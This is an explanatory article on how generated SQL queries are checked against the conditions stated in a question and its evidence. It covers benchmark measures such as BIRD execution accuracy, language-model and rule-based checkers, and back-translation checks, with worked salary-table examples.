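# Checking Generated SQL Against the Conditions in a Question: Second-Pass Language Model Checks and Their Reliability

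## Queries that run but answer the wrong question

Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard language of relational databases. Most people who want a figure from these databases cannot write SQL, but large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can write it for them. *SQLENS* (Gong, Lei and colleagues, 2025) lists AWS, Databricks and Snowflake among the data platforms that have adopted the technique.

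A generated query can run without error and return a believable number that answers a different question. A checker is any procedure meant to catch this without a correct query to compare against. It is often a second call to a language model.

### One table, two queries

A relational database keeps its data in tables. Each row is one record and each column holds one kind of fact. The schema is the list of tables and columns, with the links between them but not the data. Take a company whose `employees` table has three people in Sales:

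| name | department | status | salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Sales | A | 60,000 |
| Ben | Sales | A | 50,000 |
| Cal | Sales | I | 40,000 |

Someone asks: "What is the average salary of active employees in Sales?" The word "active" appears nowhere in the table, so the question comes with a line of explanation: "active means status = 'A'". The right query is

```sql
SELECT AVG(salary)
FROM employees
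WHERE department = 'Sales' AND status = 'A';
```

`SELECT` says what to return, here the average of the salary column. `FROM` names the table, and `WHERE` keeps only the rows that meet its conditions. Ann and Ben meet them, Cal does not, and the result is 55,000. Now suppose the model writes this instead:

```sql
SELECT AVG(salary)
FROM employees
WHERE department = 'Sales';
```

Cal is back in the average, and the result is 50,000.

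The database raises no error because the query is grammatical SQL and the table and columns exist. A misspelt column name would stop the query with an error message, but the database never receives the question, so it can't detect a missing condition. The query instead returns the average salary of everyone in Sales, which answers a different question.

Many questions need data from more than one table. `JOIN` matches rows from two tables on a shared value. For example, if a `departments` table gave each department's city, finding the average salary in Leeds would require a `JOIN` of `employees` and `departments` on the department's name. Joining on the wrong column pairs unrelated rows, and the query can still run without an error.

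### Evidence, and queries that go against it

The line "active means status = 'A'" is called evidence in the BIRD benchmark, meaning text supplied with a question that explains how its words map to the data. BIRD is a fixed set of 12,751 test questions with known answers, covering 95 databases. Li, Hui and colleagues (2023) built it and, in *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?*, define the task as a function that takes a question, a database and the evidence and returns a query. Their evidence covers arithmetic (how to compute a percentage), specialist knowledge (what a financial indicator means), synonyms, and explanations of stored values. In a basketball database, for instance, "center" corresponds to `pos = C`. The employees example is an explanation of stored values, which 70.1% of BIRD's questions need.

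Evidence can also add a requirement that isn't in the question. In an example on BIRD's website, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, loans require an owner's account according to the evidence, so the query needs the filter `account.type = 'OWNER'`. A stated condition is therefore any requirement spelled out in the question or its evidence.

In the original 2023 results on BIRD's test questions, GPT-4 scored 34.88% without this evidence and 54.89% with it. Data engineers and database students improved from 72.37% to 92.96%. Since trained people got more than a quarter of the questions wrong without the evidence, a checker that does not receive it is unlikely to do well.

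A generated query may not follow the evidence supplied to the model. Gong and colleagues give a case from BIRD that asks how many women opened accounts at the Jesenik branch. The evidence defines female as `gender = 'F'`, but the generated query filters on `gender = 'Female'`. It also uses the wrong stored value for the branch, and it returns 0 when the right answer is 26. Correcting both values would still give only 23, because the `JOIN` matches client numbers to account numbers. A count of zero might make a user suspicious, but a plausible wrong result, such as an average salary of 50,000, would not.

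A semantic error is a fault in a query that runs but does not answer the question, unlike a syntax error, which the database reports. In *NL2SQL-BUGs*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) examined the wrong queries of one text-to-SQL model, CodeS, and found that 658 of its 667 errors on BIRD were semantic, as were 168 of its 170 on Spider, an older benchmark. They sort semantic errors into 31 subtypes, and the missing status filter is an example of the one they call "Explicit Condition Missing".

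### When a wrong query returns the right number

To score a text-to-SQL system, a benchmark needs a standard of correctness. BIRD stores one human-written reference query per question (many papers call it the gold query), runs it alongside the generated query on the same database, and compares the results. Execution accuracy is the share of questions on which they match. For *N* questions, with *Vₙ* the result of the reference query and *V̂ₙ* the result of the generated one,

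$$\mathrm{EX} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[V_n = \hat{V}_n\right],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. On this measure The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* gave 80.04% for Google's Gemini-SQL2 in June 2026, about 72.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5-xhigh and about 70.9% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Even the highest of these leaves one question in five with a result that differs from the reference.

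The measure can count a wrong query as correct. If Cal's salary in the employees table rises from 40,000 to 55,000, the average for all three employees becomes 55,000, the same as the average for the two active employees. The query without the status filter then returns the same result as the reference query and counts as correct, although the query has not changed.

In *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020) made about 94 altered versions of each Spider reference query, each with a single change such as a different constant, a swapped comparison sign or a missing piece. On a single database, 5% of these versions returned the same result as the original. With 1,000 randomly generated databases, less than 1% still matched the original on every database, and some of those meant the same thing as the original.

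*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) tested the actual output of ten text-to-SQL systems on BIRD instead of artificially altered queries. For every generated query that passed the official comparison, a program searched for a small database, with at most five rows per table, on which the generated and reference queries would return different results. (The employees table with Cal at 40,000 is such a database.) For the system with the highest official score, the program found one for 207 queries, which lowered the score from 71.32% to 57.82%. The official comparison had missed a real difference in all 207 cases, but the generated query was not always the wrong one. In a hand-checked sample of 50, the reference query was at fault more often than the generated one.

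Researchers do not fully agree on whether a coincidental match is an error. Gong and colleagues define a semantic error by the output on the given database, so with Cal at 55,000 the query without the filter has none. Liu and colleagues count a query as wrong if it gives the right result only on the current data. Their definition is more useful to anyone who will run the query again after the next pay rise. It is also hard to apply, because the correctness labels in their own benchmark come mainly from comparing results, although two PhD students checked the reference queries first. Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026) argue against the looser definition in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*. If a matching result were enough, then `SELECT 16`, which reads no data and prints the number 16, would be a correct answer to any question whose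 answer happens to be 16.

### What a checker receives and returns

*Agent-Agnostic Evaluation* points out that users' questions to systems in daily use, unlike benchmark questions, come without reference queries, and that having people write those queries would take a large annotation effort.

*Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) adds that comparing results also requires a database on which both queries can run, and that a provider with many separate corporate customers may not have one.

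Alrashed and colleagues therefore define the checker's task without a reference query, as a function

$$V(q, s, d) \mapsto v,$$

where *q* is the question, *s* the generated SQL, *d* the schema and *v* the verdict. The verdict is either 0 or 1, for reject or accept, or a score from 1 to 5 that becomes a yes or no once someone picks a threshold. The evidence has no slot of its own here. In the employees example it has to travel with *q*, because otherwise nothing tells the checker that A means active rather than, say, absent.

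A checker that reads the query has one advantage over execution accuracy, because the missing status filter is equally visible in the query's text whether Cal earns 40,000 or 55,000.

### Measuring a checker on 100 queries

Suppose a system writes 100 queries, 70 of them correct and 30 wrong, and a checker sorts them like this:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct queries | 63 | 7 | 70 |
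| Wrong queries | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The checker accepts 12 of the 30 wrong queries, a false acceptance rate of 40%, and rejects 7 of the 70 correct ones, a false rejection rate of 10%. It reduces the share of wrong answers that users see from 30% to 16% (12 of 75), but it also withholds 7 correct answers.

Many papers instead report precision and recall, which depend on which class counts as "positive", meaning the one to find. If wrong queries are the positive class, precision is the share of rejected queries that are wrong (18 of 25, or 72%), and recall is the share of wrong queries that the checker rejects (18 of 30, or 60%). The checker either rejects or accepts each wrong query, so recall equals one minus the false acceptance rate. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* into one number, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is about 65% here.

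If correct queries are instead the positive class, the same verdicts give a precision of 63 out of 75 (84%), a recall of 63 out of 70 (90%) and an F1 of about 87%. Under this convention, a checker that accepts everything would catch no wrong queries but still score an F1 of 82%. Both conventions are in use, so an F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing which one it follows. Gong and colleagues treat wrong queries as positive, while Liu and colleagues treat correct queries as positive but also report "negative recall", which is recall for wrong queries.

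Another weakness of precision is that it depends on the proportion of queries that are wrong. Suppose a better system writes the SQL, so that only 10 queries in 100 are wrong, while the checker's false acceptance rate stays at 40% and its false rejection rate at 10%. The checker now rejects 6 wrong queries and 9 correct ones, and precision falls from 72% to 40%. On a set that is half wrong, roughly the balance in NL2SQL-BUGs, precision would be 86%. The false acceptance and false rejection rates do not depend on this proportion in the same way, although they can change if the remaining errors are harder to spot.

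These figures apply to a checker that answers yes or no. For a checker that gives a graded score, AUROC measures how well the scores rank the queries, regardless of threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct query scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. The example has 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of one correct and one wrong query. If acceptance counts as 1 and rejection as 0, the correct query scores higher in 63 × 18 = 1,134 pairs and ties in 882, so the AUROC is (1,134 + 441) / 2,100 = 0.75.

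*What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (Richardson, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.500 on 800 BIRD questions for the crudest check, whether the query runs and returns any rows. This check distinguished correct queries from incorrect ones no better than chance.

Calibration is how closely a checker's stated probabilities match how often the queries are actually correct. Suppose a checker gives 50 queries a 90% chance of being correct and another 50 a 70% chance, and 42 and 28 of them, respectively, turn out to be correct. The actual rates are 84% and 56%, so the checker is overconfident by 6 percentage points in the first group and 14 in the second. The expected calibration error is the average gap weighted by group size, which is 0.10 here.

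A checker that gives every query a 70% chance of being right would be perfectly calibrated on this set, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and it would be useless for deciding which queries to reject. Halving all of a well-calibrated checker's probabilities would leave its AUROC unchanged but ruin its calibration, which matters when someone sets a rule such as "show the answer only if it is at least 90% likely to be right".

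## Asking a model whether the query honours every stated condition

In a direct check, a language model is given the question and the query and asked whether the query is correct. In an evidence-violation check, it is asked only whether the query reflects every condition stated in the question and its evidence. This check doesn't cover other faults, but each objection links a specific phrase to a specific piece of SQL, so a person can confirm or dismiss it in seconds.

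### The check, step by step

The checker receives the question, the evidence, the schema and the generated SQL, and works through five steps:

1. List every condition in the question and the evidence, quoting the words that state it.
2. Use the evidence to put each condition in the database's terms.
3. Find the clause of the query that implements it. A clause is a part of a query such as `WHERE` and the filters after it.
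4. Mark the condition as met, contradicted or missing.
5. Accept the query if every condition is met. Otherwise reject it and name the clause at fault.

For the question about active employees in Sales, and the query that lacks the status filter, the list looks like this:

| Words in the question | What the database needs | Clause in the query | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| "average salary" | mean of the `salary` column | `SELECT AVG(salary)` | met |
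| "active" | `status = 'A'` | none | missing |
| "in Sales" | `department = 'Sales'` | `WHERE department = 'Sales'` | met |

Other software has to act on the verdict, so the model returns it in a fixed format with named fields:

```json
{
  "violations": [
    {
      "quote": "active employees",
      "required": "status = 'A'",
      "mark": "missing",
      "clause_at_fault": "WHERE department = 'Sales'"
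    }
  ],
  "verdict": "reject"
}
```

If the query had filtered on `status = 'Active'`, the mark would be "contradicted", because a filter exists but uses the wrong value. The difference matters when fixing the query. The repair method in *Why, Where, How* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) is based on it, inserting missing conditions and replacing mismatched ones.

Step 3 is harder than searching for the right text. The filter `WHERE department = 'Sales' OR status = 'A'` contains both required conditions but still returns 50,000, because `OR` includes Cal. The filter `status <> 'I'` (status is not I) returns the right answer, 55,000, on the three rows in the table, but it would also include someone on leave with status L. A checker should mark it as contradicted unless the schema shows that A and I are the only possible values.

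*DCMM-SQL* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which describes a text-to-SQL system from Tencent, uses a seven-step prompt of this kind. The model restates the requirements and the evidence, lists the query's columns and conditions, and then compares columns, joins, conditions and formulas before summing up. In one of the prompt's worked examples, the evidence defines a percentage as the free meal count divided by enrolment, but the query reads a ready-made percentage column, which the prompt marks as an error. The prompt's correction divides the count of free or reduced-price meals instead, so it still doesn't follow the definition. Anyone who puts worked examples in a checking prompt should first run the check on those examples.

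### Conditions that nobody stated

Suppose the question were "What is the average salary in Sales?", with no mention of active employees. The query without the status filter would then be right, and 50,000 would be the correct answer. A model may still reject the query, because salary reports often leave out people who have left the company. Leaving them out is a house convention, a rule that many organisations follow but that neither the question nor the evidence states. Other house conventions include leaving out test accounts and rounding money to two decimals.

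A checker that enforces such conventions rejects correct queries. In the earlier example of 100 queries, the checker accepted 63 of the 70 correct ones. If it also rejected one in ten of those 63 because it applied a condition the question didn't state, it would reject about 6 more, and its false rejection rate would rise from 10% to about 19%.

The prompt can also introduce conventions. One example in the *DCMM-SQL* prompt is a question about a school's mailing street address, with an instruction to use the full street name by default instead of the abbreviated one, although the question doesn't specify either. In another example, a user asks how many schools are active in San Joaquin, and the query filters on the county. The prompt lists this as an error on the grounds that San Joaquin is a city, but California has both a city and a county of that name. Instructions like these may suit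 one benchmark's reference queries but cause false rejections on another database.

Requiring a quotation for every condition, as in step 1, is a partial defence. If the model can't quote words from the question or the evidence to support a condition, that condition goes into a separate list of assumptions that does not affect the verdict. A convention that a company wants to enforce belongs in the evidence, where the model that writes the query can use it too.

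Liu and colleagues distinguish explicit conditions, which the question states, from implicit ones, which it only implies. In one of their examples, someone asks for students' names and grades in the Database course, and the correct query excludes students with no recorded grade. They count a query without this filter as an error, but a strict evidence-violation check would accept it.

The check also misses filters that nobody asked for. If the question is about everyone in Sales and the query adds `status = 'A'`, the query meets every stated condition but returns 55,000 instead of 50,000. Catching this requires also checking that each filter in the query is justified by words in the question. An extra filter is a reason to reject the query only if it could change the answer. *FALCON* (2026) sorts 100 of a small model's failed queries by cause and separates invented `WHERE` conditions from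 acceptable variations, such as an unrequested sort order or a harmless redundant condition.

### Evidence violation and its companion signals in SQLens

The example of the missing filter for active employees comes from SQLens, a framework that Gong and colleagues presented in June 2025. SQLens runs 14 tests, or "signals", on a query, and each checks for one kind of fault and points to the suspect clauses. Nine inspect the query's structure or try it on the database, and the other five use a language model. One of these five checks for evidence violation, which Gong and colleagues define as a query that contradicts the evidence in the question or in the external knowledge supplied with it.

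The prompt for this signal gives the model a question and a proposed query and asks whether the query reflects all the evidence. In its worked example, the evidence maps "more than 5 badges" to a count above 5 and "user" to the `UserId` column.

The query about the Jesenik branch clearly violates a stated condition because it uses `gender = 'Female'` instead of `'F'`. Its faulty `JOIN` is outside the scope of the check because no stated condition covers it.

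In another BIRD case, the question is about the set of cards that contains a card named "Angel of Mercy". The evidence includes the condition `name = 'Angel of Mercy'`, but the generated query omits it and filters on a fixed set code, `setCode = 'UNH'`. A reader who doesn't know the card game can't tell from the SQL whether UNH is the right set, but can easily see that the required name is missing. The reference query also counts each translation once and skips empty ones, two requirements that aren't in the quoted evidence.

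The other four model-based signals ask different questions:

- Insufficient evidence asks whether the model has enough information to judge the query at all. In a chemistry question, the evidence explains "single type bond" but not "single bond molecules", the phrase that the question uses.
- Question-clause linking has the model match each concept in the question to a clause and answer yes or no to whether it is confident in that clause. A single "no" raises the flag. In the example, the question ranks football players by average heading accuracy, but the query sorts by individual scores.
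- Column ambiguity asks whether another column could answer the question equally well. A schools database, for instance, has two columns for enrolment that cover nearly the same grades.
- The overall self-check asks whether the query correctly answers the question. One version wants true or false, and another wants a probability.

Question-clause linking is closest to steps 1 to 3 above, though it prompts the model for its confidence rather than for a comparison with the evidence. Gong and colleagues warn that all five signals can be wrong when the model misreads the question, misunderstands the supplied knowledge or favours its own output.

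### Combining signals that are often wrong

With enough queries labelled right or wrong, one could use ordinary statistics to estimate how reliable each signal is. SQLens needs no such labels because it uses weak supervision, which estimates each signal's reliability from how often the signals agree with one another.

A simplified case shows how this is possible. Suppose three signals each vote "right" or "wrong" on every query, with unknown accuracies *a₁*, *a₂* and *a₃*. Assume that each is equally accurate on right and wrong queries, that each beats guessing, and that their mistakes are independent. Let *mᵢⱼ* be the share of queries on which signals *i* and *j* agree minus the share on which they disagree. Then

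$$m_{ij} = (2a_i - 1)(2a_j - 1).$$

If signals 1 and 2 agree on 74% of queries, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, the three values of *m* are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only the first signal's accuracy:

$$(2a_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64,$$

so *a₁* is 0.9, and the other two accuracies come out at 0.8 and 0.7. Nobody had to know which queries were right.

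SQLens uses a more general model. A signal that finds a problem votes "wrong", but a single signal that finds nothing does not count as a vote for "right". Three extra voters do that job: one votes "right" when no signal at all has fired, one when no database signal has, and one when no model-based signal has. If Λ stands for all the votes and *Y* for the unknown truth about each query, SQLens chooses the parameters θ that make the observed votes most probable:

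$$\theta_{\text{opt}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\left(-\log \sum_{Y} p_{\theta}(\Lambda, Y)\right).$$

The sum runs over both possible values of *Y*, right and wrong, because the true value is unknown. The fitted model gives each query a probability of being wrong, and SQLens trains a classifier on those probabilities to make the final decision.

The weak point is that the five model-based signals may not be independent, since the same language model produces them all. If it misreads the word "active", several signals may err together, and their agreement will look like accuracy. Gong and colleagues' method estimates correlations between signals as well as their accuracies, which should reduce the problem but may not remove it.

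### Detection results on BIRD

Gong and colleagues tested SQLens on BIRD queries from four generators: a basic prompt and three published text-to-SQL systems, DIN-SQL, MAC-SQL and CHESS. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, wrote the queries in all four and also checked them, so the overall check is a self-check. The team treated wrong queries as the positive class and excluded queries that failed to run.

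| Generator | Wrong queries | Evidence violation: precision / recall | Yes/no self-check: precision / recall | All signals combined: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 589 of 1,439 | 61% / 1.9% | 58% / 10% | 58% / 49% |
| DIN-SQL | 835 of 1,380 | 91% / 15% | 87% / 43% | 82% / 76% |
| MAC-SQL | 601 of 1,504 | 87% / 4.5% | 66% / 7.8% | 63% / 45% |
| CHESS | 490 of 1,527 | 43% / 1.2% | 51% / 16% | 53% / 45% |

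A checker that flagged queries at random would have a precision equal to the share of wrong queries, which is 61% for DIN-SQL, 40% for MAC-SQL and 32% for CHESS. The evidence-violation signal's precision is well above this baseline on DIN-SQL and MAC-SQL, but only 11 points above it on CHESS. The CHESS figure is also based on only about 14 flagged queries, of which 6 were wrong, compared with about 137 on DIN-SQL, of which 125 were wrong.

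The combined detector finds far more errors than the self-check, but it also rejects more correct queries. On CHESS, the published percentages work out to about 219 wrong queries caught and 198 correct queries rejected for the combined detector, and about 77 caught and 76 rejected for the self-check. The combined detector's false rejection rate is 19%, compared with 7% for the self-check. Its verdict was right on 69.4% of the CHESS queries, while accepting every query would have been right on 67.9%.

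Some of the gap in recall comes from the threshold each method uses. When Claude gave a probability instead of a yes or no, Gong and colleagues treated anything above 0.5 as acceptance, and recall fell to between 3% and 18%. But the AUROC of those probabilities was 0.64 or 0.65 on every generator except DIN-SQL, slightly higher than the combined detector's 0.62 to 0.64. Claude ranked the queries about as well as the combined detector but scored nearly all of them above 0.5, so a stricter threshold would have caught more errors but also rejected more correct queries. The combined detector ranked queries clearly better only on DIN-SQL, with an AUROC of 0.81 against 0.73.

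### The share of violated conditions that models find

Gong and colleagues count recall for evidence violation over all wrong queries, including those with a bad join or a wrong sort order and no violated condition, so the low figures do not show that the check misses most violations. The signal caught 6 of the 490 wrong queries from CHESS. If 12 of the 490 violated the evidence, it found up to half of the violations, and if 120 did, it found at most 5%. Nobody labelled the queries by cause, so the results do not show which is closer. Precision is also hard to interpret, because a flag counts as correct whenever the query is wrong, even if the violation that the model described is imaginary.

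Liu and colleagues' benchmark, published three months before SQLens, labels the cause of each error. They asked six models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, to name the types of error in each query, and measured how often a model named a type that was present.

| Error in the query | Share named, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Stated condition missing | 36–71% |
| Stated condition wrong in at least two of column, operator and value | 24–45% |
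| Wrong value, such as `'Female'` for `'F'` | 34–49% |
| Filter that nobody asked for | 10–31% |
| Implied condition missing | 0–14% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score on queries missing a stated condition, 71%, and scored 0% on queries missing an implied one. The sample had 118 queries of the first kind and only 28 of the second.

These results are compatible with the low recall in SQLens. Queries with a missing stated condition make up 118 of the 999 wrong queries in the benchmark, so a checker that found all of them and nothing else would have a recall of 12%. Even if it also found every wrong condition and every wrong value, its recall could not exceed 45%. An evidence-violation check can therefore detect the errors it targets reliably and still miss most wrong queries.

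The 71% figure does not account for false alarms, so a model that reported a missing condition for every query would score 100%. The figure could also understate detection, since a model may detect an error but label it differently. *DataTrace* (2026) points out that the benchmark grades the kind of error and not its position, so a model can get credit without finding the clause at fault.

Later work has improved on prompting alone. In *ErrorLLM*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model (7 billion parameters) to recognise 12 types of error. They made part of the training data by deliberately damaging queries, for example by changing `'Completed'`, the value stored in the database, to `'Complete'`, and kept a damaged query only if its result changed. The rest of the data came from real mistakes by language models, labelled by another model. Removing the real mistakes lowered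 F1 by 10.6 points, compared with 1.8 points for removing the deliberately damaged queries.

On BIRD queries written by GPT-4o, the trained detector had a precision of 80% and a recall of 76%. Prompted self-detection had a precision of 48% and a recall of 29%. Its precision was barely better than chance, since 44% of the queries were wrong. These figures cover all kinds of error.

Lee and colleagues tested a much newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, on wrong queries from Liu and colleagues' benchmark that each contained exactly one error. The model named exactly the right error type for 52.7% of them. Their repair results also imply that it named no error at all for about 23 of 110 wrong queries. Because every query in the test was wrong, the test does not measure how often the model rejects correct queries. It also does not report results separately for stated conditions, and Liu and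 colleagues' figures for older models remain the most direct measurement of those.

### Choices in building the check

A checker can judge all the conditions in one model call or each in a separate call. Gong and colleagues collect all five model-based signals in a single call to save time and money, although they print a separate prompt for each. Separate calls make the model less likely to skip a condition, but they raise the chance of a false alarm. If each call wrongly flags a satisfied condition 3% of the time, and the calls err independently, a correct query with five conditions has about a 14% chance (1 − 0.97⁵) of being rejected. Lee and colleagues found that repairing errors one at a time worked better than repairing them all at once, but that result may not apply to detection.

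A compromise is to use two calls. In the first, the model lists the conditions from the question and the evidence without seeing the SQL. In the second, it compares the whole list with the query. A model that reads the SQL first may list only the conditions that the SQL already handles, in which case the check will overlook the missing ones.

A checker can return only a verdict or also give reasons. In Xie and colleagues' work, general-purpose models answer yes or no with a reason, while a model trained for the task prints only 1 or 0. A verdict without reasons takes little compute to generate. Hong and colleagues' detector, which prints only codes for error types, averages 1.45 output tokens (word fragments) per query. Reasons are more useful for correcting the query. When the checker in *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas* (2026) rejects a query,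 its explanation goes back to the model that writes the SQL, which then tries again.

If the checker gives reasons, their position matters. A language model writes from left to right, so a reason that comes after the verdict can't influence it, unless the model reasoned before answering. The true-or-false self-check in SQLens puts the verdict first and asks for an explanation only when the query is wrong. The seven-step prompt in *DCMM-SQL* puts the analysis first and the conclusion last, which is safer for a check that depends on comparing a list with a query. If the reasons include quotations, a few lines of code can check that the quoted words appear in the question and the quoted clause appears in the SQL, and discard any objection that fails.

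The last choice is whether to show the checker the reasoning of the model that wrote the query. SQLens, *DCMM-SQL* and the cost-aware system all leave it out of their checking prompts. The reasoning may reveal an assumption that is not visible in the SQL, such as "the table lists only current staff", but the checker may accept that assumption and mark the missing status filter as unnecessary. It is safer to have the checker reach its verdict from the question, the evidence, the schema and the SQL, and to use the reasoning afterwards to explain how the error arose.

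## Checking by rules, by back-translation and by test data

A direct check depends on a model reading SQL correctly. Rule-based checkers instead use fixed rules to search the SQL for constructs that the question's wording calls for. A round-trip check has a model translate the query back into a question, so that a second call can compare two questions in ordinary language. A synthetic-data check runs the query on a small invented database and compares the result with an answer that a model worked out from the question.

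### Rules that link words to SQL

PV-SQL is a text-to-SQL system that checks its own queries with fixed rules and repairs the ones that fail. Tian and Zhang (2026), in *PV-SQL*, list ten types of rule. Each links words in the question to a construct that the SQL must then contain:

| Rule | Words that trigger it | What the SQL must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct | "unique", "different" | `DISTINCT` or `GROUP BY` |
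| Top-k | "top 3", "worst 10" | `LIMIT` with the same number, plus `ORDER BY` for "top" |
| Ranking | "rank", "position" | a ranking function such as `RANK()` |
| Count | "how many", "number of" | `COUNT` |
| Percentage | "percent", "ratio", "rate" | a division, or a multiplication by 100 |
| Sum | "total", "combined" | `SUM` |
| Average | "average", "mean" | `AVG` |
| Extreme | "largest", "least" | `MAX` or `MIN`, or a sort with `LIMIT 1` |
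| Temporal | "latest", "oldest" | `ORDER BY` on a date column, in the right direction |
| Comparison | "more than", "at least" | `>`, `<`, `>=` or `<=` |

`DISTINCT` removes duplicate rows, `GROUP BY` gives one row per group, `ORDER BY` sorts, and `LIMIT` keeps only the first few rows. The program looks for the words in the question, splits the SQL into its parts and checks for the required construct. It doesn't call a model, so the same question and query always get the same verdict.

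In the employees example, only the word "average" triggers a rule. Both queries contain `AVG(salary)`, so both pass, and the check does not detect the missing status filter.

In Tian and Zhang's worked example, the check does catch a missing filter. A user wants the top 3 unique product categories by the percentage of California customers' orders that shipped late in 2023. The first query calculates a percentage and groups by category, but it has no `LIMIT 3` and no filter on the year. The checker reports both faults, and its message about the missing year filter is that "2023" must appear in the SQL. The model then adds a sort, the limit and a filter on the order date.

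None of the ten published rules produces that message about the year. The temporal rule applies to words such as "latest" and requires a sort by date, not a filter. The message therefore comes from an unlisted rule, perhaps one requiring numbers in the question to reappear in the query. Even that rule would not require `'A'` in the employees example, because the patterns run on the text of the question, and the code A appears only in the evidence.

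A rule for this case takes a few lines of Python. The function below collects every quoted value that follows an equals sign in the evidence, and returns the ones that the query lacks:

```python
import re

def missing_values(evidence, sql):
    values = re.findall(r"=\s*'([^']*)'", evidence)
    return [v for v in values if f"'{v}'" not in sql]
```

It returns `['A']` for the evidence "active means status = 'A'" and the query without the filter. It would also catch two of the BIRD errors described earlier, the filter on `'Female'` instead of `'F'` and the missing card name. It would accept the faulty version with `OR`, because the text `'A'` is present. It would raise a false alarm whenever the evidence explains a value that the question does not ask about, for example if the same line also defined `status = 'I'`.

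### What the rules catch and what a model does in their place

Tian and Zhang tested the rules for false alarms by applying them to BIRD's 1,534 reference queries. 99.39% of the queries satisfied every condition the rules had extracted from their questions, and about 9 failed.

*GBV-SQL* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) discusses, for another reason, a BIRD question that shows how a false alarm could arise. The question asks for the charter number of the school whose average writing score is 499. The database already stores that average in a column, so the reference query filters on the column and contains no `AVG`. Under its published wording, the average rule would reject this correct query. The repair would then push the model towards averaging the averages, which is the mistake in the generated query that *GBV-SQL* shows.

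The 99.39% does not measure how many errors the rules catch, because a program with no rules would score 100% on the same test. Another of Tian and Zhang's experiments gives some idea of what the rules miss. They took the questions that PV-SQL still got wrong, derived the conditions from the reference query instead of from the question, and ran the repairs again. This fixed 15.7% of the failures, which would raise accuracy on BIRD from 65.1% to about 70.6%. For the other 84%, the model still did not write a correct query, even with a perfect list of conditions in this format.

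PV-SQL first checks that the query is grammatical, then that it runs, and then that it satisfies the rules. If any check fails, the model receives the query and a description of the fault and tries again, up to five times. These repairs removed 90.82% of the violations, but in 8.71% of cases they broke a condition the query had previously met. A violation counts as removed when the required construct appears in the SQL, which doesn't guarantee a right answer.

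Tian and Zhang also ran the system without repairs, and with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, doing the verification in place of the rules. GPT-4o wrote the queries in every version. The scores are execution accuracy:

| Version | BIRD | Mini-Dev (500 BIRD questions) | Spider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and repair | 65.1% | 63.8% | 77.7% |
| No repair | 61.8% | 60.8% | 77.0% |
| Model verification and repair | 59.1% | 53.8% | 76.9% |

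The model check did worse than no check on all three sets, though the difference on Spider was negligible. On BIRD, the model check reduced the number of correct answers by about 41, while the rules increased it by about 51. Some of that increase comes from the grammar and execution checks, which the version without repair also lacks.

The loss arose either because the model rejected correct queries and then made them wrong, or because its list of conditions, which is also included in the prompt for generating the SQL, led to worse queries in the first place. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Missed errors cannot explain the loss, because a wrong query that passes the check is left unchanged.

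The result counts against the two-call design recommended in the previous section, because the model verification had the same structure. But its second call also covered joins, sorting and output format, and it did not require the model to quote the words each objection was based on. GPT-4o is also an old model now. A narrower check with a newer model could do better, but anyone who connects a model check to automatic repair should measure accuracy with and without the check.

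### Translating the query back into a question

Alrashed and colleagues, whose definition of a checker appeared earlier, built a round-trip check from two model calls. In the first, a back-translator *R* receives the SQL *s* and the schema *d* and writes the question *q′* that the SQL would answer. In the second, a critic *C* compares this with the user's question *q* and returns a score *v* from 1 (no match) to 5 (same meaning):

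$$q' = R(s, d), \qquad v = C(q, q').$$

The check accepts the query if the score is at least 4. Other thresholds gave much worse results.

The back-translator might translate the faulty employees query as "What is the average salary in the Sales department?" The user asked about active employees, so a critic can detect the missing word "active" by comparing the two questions, which requires no knowledge of SQL.

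The back-translator must not receive the user's question. If it did, it could copy the word "active" into its translation even though the SQL has no such condition, and the critic would then find that the two questions match. Without the question, the translation could include the missing condition only by chance.

The critic may also reject a faithful translation of the correct query, such as "the average salary of Sales employees with status A", because it is given only the two questions and not the evidence. The back-translator can write "active" instead only if the column descriptions in the schema explain the code. Giving the evidence to the critic would solve this, but it would be riskier to give it to the back-translator, since BIRD's evidence is specific to one question and so contains hints about that question.

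Back-translators also make mistakes. In *SPFT-SQL* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model wrote questions for 200 Spider reference queries. Human judges found that only 113 of them (56.5%) meant the same as the original question, so even a perfect critic would have rejected more than four in ten of these reference queries. After further training, the figure rose to 187 (93.5%). A team that plans to use a cheap model as the back-translator can run this test first, because it needs only questions with trusted queries.

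Chen and colleagues use a more detailed translation. Their model explains what the query does and how each part executes, then compares the explanation with the question and corrects the SQL if they differ. The model then chooses between the old and new queries, given the results of both. Unlike PV-SQL's loop, this last step offers some protection against harmful repairs.

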